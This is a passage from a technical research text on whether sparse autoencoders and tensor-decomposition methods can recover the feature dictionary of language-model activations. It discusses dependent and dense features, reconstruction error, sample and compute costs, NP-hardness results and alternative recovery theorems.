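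Finite precision contributes even less. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding a vector's coordinates moves it by about 0.15 percent of its length. If these displacements were independent, ρ would be 0.0015 and an exact antipodal pair would score about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But ordinary rounding is deterministic. It gives identical directions the same error and opposite directions opposite errors, so the pairs stay identical or opposite. Rounding the activations does not help either, because it perturbs only the samples.

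Initial randomness is more likely to survive training in large networks, as results from the larger toy models of Cowsik and colleagues suggest. An overlap between two rare features also adds little to the training loss, because it causes an error only when one of them is present. We therefore expect rare features to keep more of their initial randomness.

Researchers could estimate the random part of feature directions by training the same language model from several random seeds. They could then find the directions for a set of labelled concepts in each model and compare the Gram matrices, which do not change when the whole space is rotated. If the cosine between "Monday" and "Tuesday" were 0.62 in every model, the random part of those directions would have to be small or highly coordinated. Wide variation across models would be encouraging but would not prove that each direction varies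 independently.

### What dependent codes do to the tensor

With independent codes, the fourth-cumulant tensor K₄ has one term per feature. To see what dependence adds, take two features and a fixed vector u, and write s = u·a₁ and t = u·a₂. The fourth cumulant of the activation along u is

κ₄(u·x) = κ₁₁₁₁s⁴ + 4κ₁₁₁₂s³t + 6κ₁₁₂₂s²t² + 4κ₁₂₂₂st³ + κ₂₂₂₂t⁴.

The coefficients are joint cumulants of the two strengths. For example, κ₁₁₂₂ involves the first strength twice and the second twice. The three middle coefficients are zero if the features are independent. Otherwise they are generally nonzero, and K₄ contains products that mix a₁ and a₂.

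Suppose "animal" is present on 0.2 percent of tokens and "bird" on half of those, always at strength 1. "Bird" never occurs without "animal", so the activation is a₁ on 0.1 percent of tokens, a₁ + a₂ on another 0.1 percent, and zero on the rest. For features this rare, the fourth cumulant is almost the same as the average fourth power, so

K₄ ≈ 0.001 a₁^⊗4 + 0.001 (a₁ + a₂)^⊗4,

where v^⊗4 means v⊗v⊗v⊗v. This tensor has two terms, as it should, but the second points along a₁ + a₂ instead of a₂. If a₁ and a₂ are orthogonal, the recovered direction for "bird" is wrong by 45 degrees. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem, since the two recovered directions have a squared-Gram score of 0.5.

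An SAE makes the same mistake when it absorbs a parent feature into its child, so replacing SAEs with a tensor algorithm would not solve the problem of hierarchies. The causes are different, though, since the SAE merges the directions because this reduces its sparsity penalty, while the tensor algorithm finds the two vectors that occur in the data.

Partial dependence adds terms. Let two rare features each have probability p, and let c be the amount by which their probability of occurring together exceeds p². To a good approximation,

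K₄ ≈ (p − c)(a₁^⊗4 + a₂^⊗4) + c(a₁ + a₂)^⊗4.

Two features now produce three terms. If features tend to avoid each other, c is negative and the third term remains. In 768 dimensions, order-five methods can handle at most 295,296 terms. A dictionary of 24,576 features would exceed this limit if each feature depended on more than about 22 others, even if we ignore groups of three or more.

Features in language clearly depend on each other. "Bird" implies "animal" by definition, month names tend to appear together in Prieto and colleagues' word statistics, and a token that means Monday does not also mean Tuesday. The amount of dependence is harder to measure from SAE codes because absorption removes many of the parent-child pairs.

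Independence alone would not be enough for SAEs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses a formal model of the data used in toy experiments. It argues that feature splitting and hedging (where a column mixes in part of another feature's direction) depend on how often two features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present on half of inputs occur together on a quarter of them. K₄ has no cross terms for these features, but an SAE may still mix them. The paper also argues that splitting and hedging can both occur in narrow SAEs as well as wide ones.

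### Features that are active on much of the text

The recovery model also assumes sparse codes, but some SAE columns are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense columns come from SAE training or from the network's activations. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense columns from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense columns. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser columns, dense columns still appeared. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 columns.

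The dense columns tend to form antipodal pairs. For each column, Sun and colleagues looked for a partner and multiplied the cosine between the two encoder vectors by the cosine between the two decoder vectors. Most columns active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9. They found no nearly identical pairs, so both cosines must be below −0.9, meaning the partners point in nearly opposite directions. One such pair limits the whole learned dictionary's squared-Gram score to at most 0.19. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

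Sun and colleagues interpret each pair as a single line that the SAE needs two columns to represent. If so, the low score is a property of the SAE, not the network. The codes are still a problem, because many dense columns track quantities that are always relevant. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, while others promote words that begin with a certain letter. Near the output, a few affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. These quantities are neither sparse nor independent of the other features in a text.

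Some pairs in the middle layers don't have a fixed meaning. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues changed the activation along such pairs and asked a language model which of the two concepts the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. A dictionary could still contain such a direction, but no single label would fit it in every text.

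Dense features also make the tensor harder to use. A feature present on about 21 percent of tokens vanishes from K₄. One present on half of them, at strength 1, has a weight of −0.125, which is 125,000 times the magnitude of the weight of a feature present once in a million tokens. A tiny relative error in the dense part could therefore hide the rare feature.

### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs leave a substantial part of the activations unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues quote their fit for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With M columns in the SAE, the unexplained fraction of the variance is about

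0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317).

This gives 31 percent for 16,384 columns and 22 percent for about a million. The limit of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might do better. More recent SAEs have similar errors. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports 15 to 18 percent on Pythia, and Korznikov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE has an error of 15 percent on Gemma-2-2B.

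An error this large would be harmless if it were Gaussian and independent of the codes, since its fourth cumulant would then be zero. A result by Gao and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, makes a Gaussian component plausible. Adding columns to an SAE reduced the error on purely Gaussian data very slowly, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. An SAE of any practical size would therefore leave a Gaussian part of the activations almost entirely unexplained.

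But much of the error is predictable. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error vector, and the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance, depending on the SAE. They conclude that SAEs largely fail to learn some linear subspaces. Another linear fit predicted the squared length of the error with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

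In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity. An SAE trained on this part left more of the variance unexplained than one trained on the predictable part (59 percent compared with 54), and its columns were slightly harder to interpret. Choosing the codes with a slower, more powerful method reduced the total error a little but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause.

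The error's predictable length matters for the guarantees because it means the error depends on the text. Suppose the error is Gaussian on every token, with variance 1 on half of them and 4 on the other half. The average fourth power is 3 × (1 + 16)/2 = 25.5, and three times the square of the average variance is 3 × 2.5² = 18.75. The fourth cumulant is the difference, 6.75, whereas it would be zero if the variance were the same on every token.

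To compare this with the weights of features, suppose each 768-dimensional activation has 40 active features of strength 1, and the error adds a fifth as much variance as the features do. If the error is spread evenly over all directions and its size varies as above, its fourth cumulant along any direction is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is about the same as the weight of a feature present on one token in ten thousand, which is about 10⁻⁴, and about a million times larger than the checklist's example tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰.

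An algorithm could subtract an error this regular because its form would be known, but we don't know the form of real errors. Better conditioning would raise the tolerance for error, but even for an orthonormal dictionary, Ma and colleagues' bound requires an error smaller than the weight of the rarest feature. The SAE's error is only a rough guide to the noise in the linear model, because some of that error may come from features that a better dictionary would include. But until someone finds such a dictionary, we have no evidence that the true noise is small enough.

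### Samples and computation

A fourth-order tensor in 768 dimensions has 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, but only 1.5 × 10¹⁰ of them are distinct because the order of the indices does not matter. Storing the distinct entries in double precision takes about 117 gigabytes. The fifth-order tensor has 2.3 × 10¹² distinct entries, which take up 18 terabytes. For a wider model such as Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the fourth-order tensor alone would take up about nine terabytes.

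The number of samples needed depends mainly on how rare the features are. We assume the same model with 40 active features of strength 1, random and well-conditioned directions, no dense features, and no unexplained error. Along any one direction, the other features act like noise with variance 40/768. The table gives our rough estimates of how many activation vectors are needed to keep the sampling error below a tenth of a feature's weight.

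| How often the feature occurs | Samples if its direction is known | Samples if its direction is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| Once in 10,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Once in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Once in a million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column is larger because an algorithm that has no information about where to search needs a small error in all 295,296 dimensions of the product space at once. The estimates also treat the samples as independent. Neighbouring tokens come from the same text and share many features, so real activations would require more samples.

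Shi and colleagues report that two standard protocols train each SAE for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens. Features that occur once in a thousand tokens would require about seven times as many tokens, which is feasible. Features that occur once in a million would require about a hundred times as much text as the largest language models are trained on. Both figures are still far fewer than the 10²⁰ samples implied by a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, entirely because we assume good conditioning.

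Computing power is less of an obstacle. Adding one activation vector to the fourth-order tensor takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, roughly 130 times as many as an SAE with 24,576 columns uses per vector in a training step. Adding 3.5 × 10¹¹ samples takes about 10²² operations. According to Shi and colleagues, training the more than 400 SAEs of Gemma Scope took more than 20 percent of GPT-3's training computation, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations. A large laboratory could therefore build the tensor for a model as narrow as GPT-2 small, but the computation grows with the fourth power of the width.

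### A guarantee for a different algorithm

If a network met every condition so far, the theorems would show that the data are enough to determine its dictionary, but not that an SAE finds it. SAE training starts from random weights and follows the gradient of a reconstruction loss, so it can stop at a poor solution. Absorption shows that even the solution with the lowest loss may be wrong.

Experiments with known features confirm that an SAE can reconstruct data well without recovering the correct features. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, which includes hierarchies, correlations and features of very different frequencies. SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed this data well but recovered the features poorly. They lowered their reconstruction error by using the overlaps between the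 true directions, without learning the directions themselves.

A similar gap appears in trained networks when researchers know some of what the network represents. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, and tested whether the SAE columns matched properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage of these properties, while linear probes trained with labels scored 0.98. The activations contained nearly all the information about these properties, but the SAEs had separated out only part of it. The labels gave the probes an advantage, so the comparison does not show how well another unsupervised method would have done.

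Conversely, an SAE may be able to learn a network's dictionary even if the network violates the tensor conditions. A tensor algorithm uses only averages of fourth or fifth powers, while an SAE uses each activation and can exploit the fact that few features are active at once. For example, if the features of a pentagon occur one at a time, a method that looks for sparse codes could find the five directions, as with the weekdays, although the fifth-order tensor cannot identify them.

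Running simultaneous diagonalization on the synthetic samples that Korznikov and colleagues used to test SAEs could separate the two kinds of failure. Those samples were built from random directions in 100 dimensions, and three of the four types of SAE largely failed on them. The experiment would show whether a tensor algorithm succeeds where those SAEs fail, and how many samples it needs. An ordinary computer can store the required fifth-order tensor, which has only 92 million distinct entries.

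## Does structure make recovery hard, or only defeat one method?

Simultaneous diagonalization of the fifth-order tensor cannot recover a dictionary that fails the squared-Gram test, but a method that uses the data differently might. Proving that a kind of structure is hard for every efficient method usually means encoding in it a problem that is already believed to be intractable.

### What the hardness proofs build

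Håstad proved in 1990 that finding the rank of an order-three tensor is NP-hard. The rank is the smallest number of terms u⊗v⊗w that sum to the tensor. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) lists the matrices that Håstad used and extends his result to the real numbers.

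The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₄ is true". Håstad turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a tensor, a stack of 3v + c matrices with v + 2c + 2 rows and 3v columns, whose entries are all 0, 1 or −1. The tensor's rank is at most 4v + 2c exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the tensor measures 902 × 300 × 700 and the rank threshold is 1,200.

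The rank is also the number of rank-one matrices needed to build every matrix in the stack as a weighted sum. Each variable contributes three matrices to the stack, which take four rank-one matrices to build. If eₖ is the vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, one choice of the four includes e₁⊗e₂ᵢ₋₁, which stands for "xᵢ is true", and another includes e₁⊗(e₂ᵢ₋₁ + e₂ᵢ), which stands for "xᵢ is false". Each clause contributes one matrix, which takes two more rank-one matrices if the choices satisfy the clause and three if they don't. Finding the shortest decomposition therefore means finding a satisfying assignment.

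These tensors have little in common structurally with a polygon or a tree. Many of their terms have the same vector e₁ in the first position but different vectors in the second. This cannot happen in the cumulant tensor of a dictionary, where each term has the same vector in every position. This difference does not rule out hardness, since *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (2021) reports that rank is also hard to compute for symmetric tensors. A second difference is that recovery theorems deal with data that determine the dictionary, whereas a formula with several satisfying assignments gives a tensor with several shortest decompositions, so no algorithm could tell which one was the original.

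*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that dictionary learning itself is NP-hard when the task is to find a dictionary and codes that reproduce given data vectors exactly, with as few non-zero code entries as possible. The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of finding, for a given matrix M of zeros and ones, an invertible matrix B such that BM has the fewest non-zero entries. If the columns of M are the data, B⁻¹ is the best dictionary and the columns of BM are the best codes.

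Each dictionary in Tillmann's construction is a square, invertible matrix B⁻¹, so it is not overcomplete. Its columns a are linearly independent, and so are the products a⊗a, which gives the dictionary a positive squared-Gram score. If the codes were independent and non-Gaussian, a square dictionary would be one of the easier cases for tensor methods. The difficulty comes from the data, which can be almost any list of zeros and ones and need not come from independent features.

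Tillmann also shows that the problem is NP-hard "in the strong sense", which indicates that the difficulty does not depend on badly conditioned input numbers. Even finding codes close to the sparsest possible is intractable under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, give a second proof of NP-hardness, based on a problem about dividing graphs.

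### Could polytopes, circles or hierarchies be hard?

No one appears to have published a proof that polytopes, circles or hierarchies make recovery computationally hard, and small polytopes are unlikely to. A pentagon has five directions however large the dictionary is, so a program given its plane could search a fine grid of possible directions in a fixed amount of time. A hard family needs many parts that constrain one another, and shapes in orthogonal subspaces don't. In Håstad's tensors, by contrast, one variable can appear in many clauses, so the choice made for one clause limits the choices for others.

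Concepts that combine freely share parts, so they would be a more natural place to look for a hardness proof. But shared parts alone don't make recovery hard. The nine colour-and-shape combinations in Leask and colleagues' example share six basic directions and still score 0.5 on the squared-Gram test.

### Two features on one line

An antipodal pair defeats the tensor method but can be easy for other methods. Let two features have directions a and −a, and suppose for now that all other features are orthogonal to a. The fourth-cumulant tensor K₄ merges them into one term but still reveals the line through a. The component of an activation along this line is

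t = a·x = z₁ − z₂.

If strengths are never negative and the two features never occur together, the ReLU decoder of the toy models separates them exactly by the sign of t. We can therefore use K₄ to find the line, then project each activation onto it.

This decoder also works well if the features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is independently present with probability p, at strength 1, the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. That is 99 percent at p = 0.01, but only 57 percent at p = 0.3.

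*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the failure. Two opposite features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and a third feature, orthogonal to both, has strength 0.5. The projection is t = 0.2, so the decoder returns 0.2 for the first feature, zero for the second and 0.5 for the third. The first feature now looks weaker than the third, although it is twice as strong. Opposite features that tend to occur together would often cause such errors. The method also fails if strengths can be negative, because t = −1 could then mean either z₁ = −1 or z₂ = 1.

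In a crowded dictionary, other features add noise to t. With 40 active features of strength 1 in random directions in 768 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.23. If we count the first feature as present when t exceeds 0.8, we miss about 19 percent of its occurrences and get false alarms on about 0.02 percent of tokens. These error rates are acceptable for a feature present on 1 percent of tokens. For one present on one token in 10,000, false alarms outnumber correct detections by nearly three to one. Rare pairs therefore need a decoder that estimates the other features and subtracts them.

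An ordinary SAE's training objective leads to the same split by sign. Dorrell solves the case where all the data lie on one line and finds that an optimal SAE needs at most two columns, even if the data form several clumps. With a small sparsity penalty, one column is enough when more than half the data are at one end of the range, and otherwise the SAE uses two opposite columns. For a rare antipodal pair, t is usually zero, which is between the two ends, so the SAE learns both directions, as it would for one feature with signed strengths.

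The squared-Gram test does not detect errors in decoding. A triangle scores 0.75, but in another example from Cui and colleagues, features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 along its three directions are decoded as 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. A decoder that searches for sparse non-negative codes would do better by finding (0.4, 0.2, 0), which identifies two of the three features but still makes every strength 0.3 too low. No decoder can recover the missing 0.3 from the activation alone.

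### Solving orthogonal blocks one at a time

The fifth-order tensor cannot determine the five directions of a pentagon, but we can often find the plane that contains them. Suppose the dictionary consists of shapes in mutually orthogonal subspaces, and the codes in different subspaces are independent. The following procedure is our own derivation:

1. Draw two random vectors g and h, and use them to sum K₄ over two of its indices. This gives the n × n matrix M = Σⱼ κ₄(zⱼ)(g·aⱼ)(h·aⱼ)aⱼaⱼᵀ.
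2. Compute the eigenvectors of M. Multiplication by M keeps each vector within its own subspace, so if the eigenvalues are all different, each eigenvector lies in a single subspace.
3. Repeat with new random vectors. Eigenvectors from different subspaces are always orthogonal, while those from the same subspace generally overlap between runs. The groups of overlapping eigenvectors therefore span the subspaces.
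4. Project the activations onto each subspace and solve the smaller problem there.

In 768 dimensions, M has about 590,000 entries and we can estimate it directly from samples, so nobody has to store the full tensor.

Suppose one of the subspaces contains a pentagon whose features are each present on 1 percent of tokens. When at least one of the five is present, only one is present 98 percent of the time. Nearly all non-zero projections therefore lie on one of five rays, and a histogram of their angles has five sharp peaks. If the subspace instead contained a continuous circle with all angles equally common, the histogram would be flat, correctly indicating that there is no finite list of directions to find.

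If the subspaces are linearly independent but not orthogonal, whitening the activations makes them orthogonal. Their dimensions still cannot add up to more than n, which limits the number of features. The most crowded shape found in the toy models, the square antiprism, has eight directions in three dimensions, so 768 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 features in this way. A dictionary of 24,576 features would need larger or overlapping subspaces.

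Hierarchies also limit the procedure. It can separate unrelated trees if they occupy different subspaces, but it leaves "animal" and "bird" in the same block because their codes are dependent.

### Guarantees with other conditions on the directions

Several recovery theorems replace the condition on products a⊗a with low coherence, which means that all directions are nearly orthogonal. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) analyse an algorithm that compares samples in pairs. If coherence is low and few features are active in each sample, two samples have a large inner product mainly when they share a feature. The algorithm links these pairs, finds groups of samples that share one feature, and estimates a direction from each group.

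Agarwal and colleagues (2014) study a method that alternates between estimating the codes from the current dictionary and the dictionary from the current codes. Their theorem requires small groups of columns to be nearly orthogonal and the starting dictionary's error to be at most of order 1/s², where s is the number of active features. For 40 active features, that bound is about 0.0006, ignoring constant factors.

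Low coherence rules out antipodal pairs, pentagons and siblings with a cosine of 0.8, although the siblings pass the squared-Gram test if their offsets are independent. The coordinate axes together with scaled Hadamard columns have low coherence but fail that test. Neither condition implies the other, so failing one doesn't show that a dictionary is hard to recover.

The coherence theorems also require very sparse codes. Arora and colleagues' theorem requires the number of active features to stay below c/(μ log n), where c is a constant, μ is the coherence and n is the dimension. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.2 and the limit is about 0.75c, so even random directions may not satisfy the theorem at this size.

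Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2015) require a bound on the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ rather than low coherence. This eigenvalue measures how much the directions concentrate in any part of the space. It is 2 for orthogonal antipodal pairs, 2.5 for pentagons and 3.5 for seven evenly spaced directions in a plane. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions it is about 44. A cluster of 100 siblings with a pairwise cosine of 0.8 raises it to at least 80, so large clusters are more of a problem for this theorem than small polytopes.

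Their method uses averages of a high even power d. If features are rarely active together, the average of (u·x)ᵈ is roughly a weighted sum of (u·aⱼ)ᵈ, and for large d this sum is greatest when u is close to a feature direction. For a regular pentagon with equal weights, the sum is the same in every direction of the plane for d = 2, 4, 6 and 8. At d = 10, it peaks at the five feature directions, but the peaks are less than 1 percent above its average over all directions in the plane. At d = 20, they are 17 percent above it. The pentagon is therefore identifiable in principle, but a tensor of order 20 is far too large for any computer. An even power also cannot distinguish a from −a.

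In exchange, Barak and colleagues make strong assumptions about the codes. Features must have similar weights and rarely be strong at the same time, and their strengths must have symmetric signs. Non-negative strengths violate the last condition, but if the features are independent, subtracting one randomly chosen activation from another fixes this. The difference is A(z − z′), whose code has symmetric signs and up to twice as many non-zero entries.

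### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

The theorems above concern other algorithms, whereas Cui and colleagues analyse the SAE's own loss. Their SAE uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. They consider the limit of extreme sparsity, in which almost every non-zero input contains only one feature. They state that the true dictionary minimizes the loss if no two of its directions have a positive inner product, and that it is the only minimizer if the SAE also has exactly as many columns as there are features. The inner-product condition allows antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, but it limits the dictionary to 2n directions.

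The uniqueness claim needs a further condition. For example, if the true features are two orthogonal antipodal pairs in a plane, a ReLU SAE has zero loss both when its four columns match them and when all four are rotated by 45 degrees, because the rotated columns still reconstruct every point in the plane. A TopK SAE with one active column rules out the rotation, as does a sparsity penalty, because the rotated columns need two active entries where the true ones need one. In this example, K₄ determines the two lines but not how many features lie on each, while the ReLU loss without a penalty cannot determine the lines.

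In a separate theorem, Cui and colleagues state that the true dictionary is optimal for polygons at any level of sparsity. This is false for a triangle if the ReLU SAE has four columns. Two axes and their negatives reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, but the triangle's directions leave some error when two features occur together.

The underlying problem is that the loss measures errors in the activation, not in the codes. For example, when both features of an antipodal pair are active and cancel, an all-zero code reconstructs the activation perfectly. Cui and colleagues therefore propose giving less weight to activation coordinates that mix more features. They report that this makes SAE features easier to interpret.

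*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that each data point contains at most s features and that the matrix of codes is approximately invertible in a suitable sense, so that one can solve for the directions. The number of features can be unknown, in which case the theorem identifies the smallest set that explains the data. Choosing the smallest set doesn't by itself resolve hierarchies, because if the only activations are a₁ and a₁ + a₂, the dictionaries {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₁ + a₂} both explain them with two columns. The theorem also needs at least as many data points as features, which is a mild requirement for SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

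Dorrell reports that Tang and colleagues (2025) analyse an approximate SAE loss, valid when features are sparse enough, and prove that only the true features minimize it. His own analysis does not assume that the data come from a sparse dictionary. He asks which learned features can be stable, meaning that no small change to their codes lowers the loss. A set of features meets his condition for stability, whatever the angles between them, if the others still cover their full range of strengths whenever one is absent. Mutually exclusive categories also meet it at any angles if all of them are absent at least half the time. Antipodal pairs, polygons and circles of weekdays can therefore all be stable.

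Hierarchies prevent exact recovery even if the SAE leaves out the narrower feature. Suppose the learned dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", and "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Dorrell shows that the optimal "dog" column must include part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two true directions are orthogonal. For SAEs, this dependence between codes is a more serious problem than the angles between directions.

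The table compares the conditions on directions, assuming the codes meet each theorem's requirements. The last row concerns only stability, which does not guarantee that training finds the true directions.

| Condition | Antipodal pair | Pentagon | Seven directions in a plane | Siblings with cosine 0.8 | Axes and Hadamard columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive squared-Gram score | no | no | no | yes | no |
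| Low coherence | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Bounded largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ | yes, as one line | yes | yes | yes, in small clusters | yes |
| No positive inner products | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dorrell's stability condition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every shape in the table satisfies at least one condition other than the squared-Gram test. But none of the theorems that use these conditions covers a realistic SAE, because each also makes assumptions about sparsity, independence or optimization that language models and SAE training may not meet.

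### Changing the model instead

Another option is to choose a convenient dictionary and train the model to use it. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference*. They took an existing SAE with 65,536 columns and trained it further on mathematics problems, adding a penalty on the squared inner products between columns. They then fixed the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that everything the later layers receive passes through 20 active columns. With the decoder fixed, they fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder to work with it.

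That layer then has no dictionary to recover, because every activation leaving the SAE is a sparse combination of known columns. To test whether the columns work as separate features, Miller and colleagues replaced one feature with another whenever the first became active. In one example, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the arithmetic problem. They tested 12 features for first names this way and report that a stronger penalty made the effects of such replacements more isolated.

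Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalty strengths and, if anything, rose slightly. But the baseline was a model fine-tuned around an SAE without the penalty, so the comparison does not measure the loss of accuracy from passing all information through 20 columns, which could be much larger than any loss from the penalty. The comparison also covers only mathematics, the subject on which the researchers had fine-tuned the model.

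The penalty also does not guarantee good conditioning. With 65,536 columns in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine cannot fall more than about 3.5 percent below its value for random directions, and one exact antipodal pair would barely affect this average. If the columns have a fixed length, the penalty does not push an exact pair apart, because the squared cosine is at its maximum there, so its gradient is zero. A squared-Gram test on the final decoder would show whether such pairs remain.

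Fine-tuning may have changed which features the network uses, so even a perfectly conditioned decoder for the fine-tuned model would not be evidence about the feature directions in the original Gemma.
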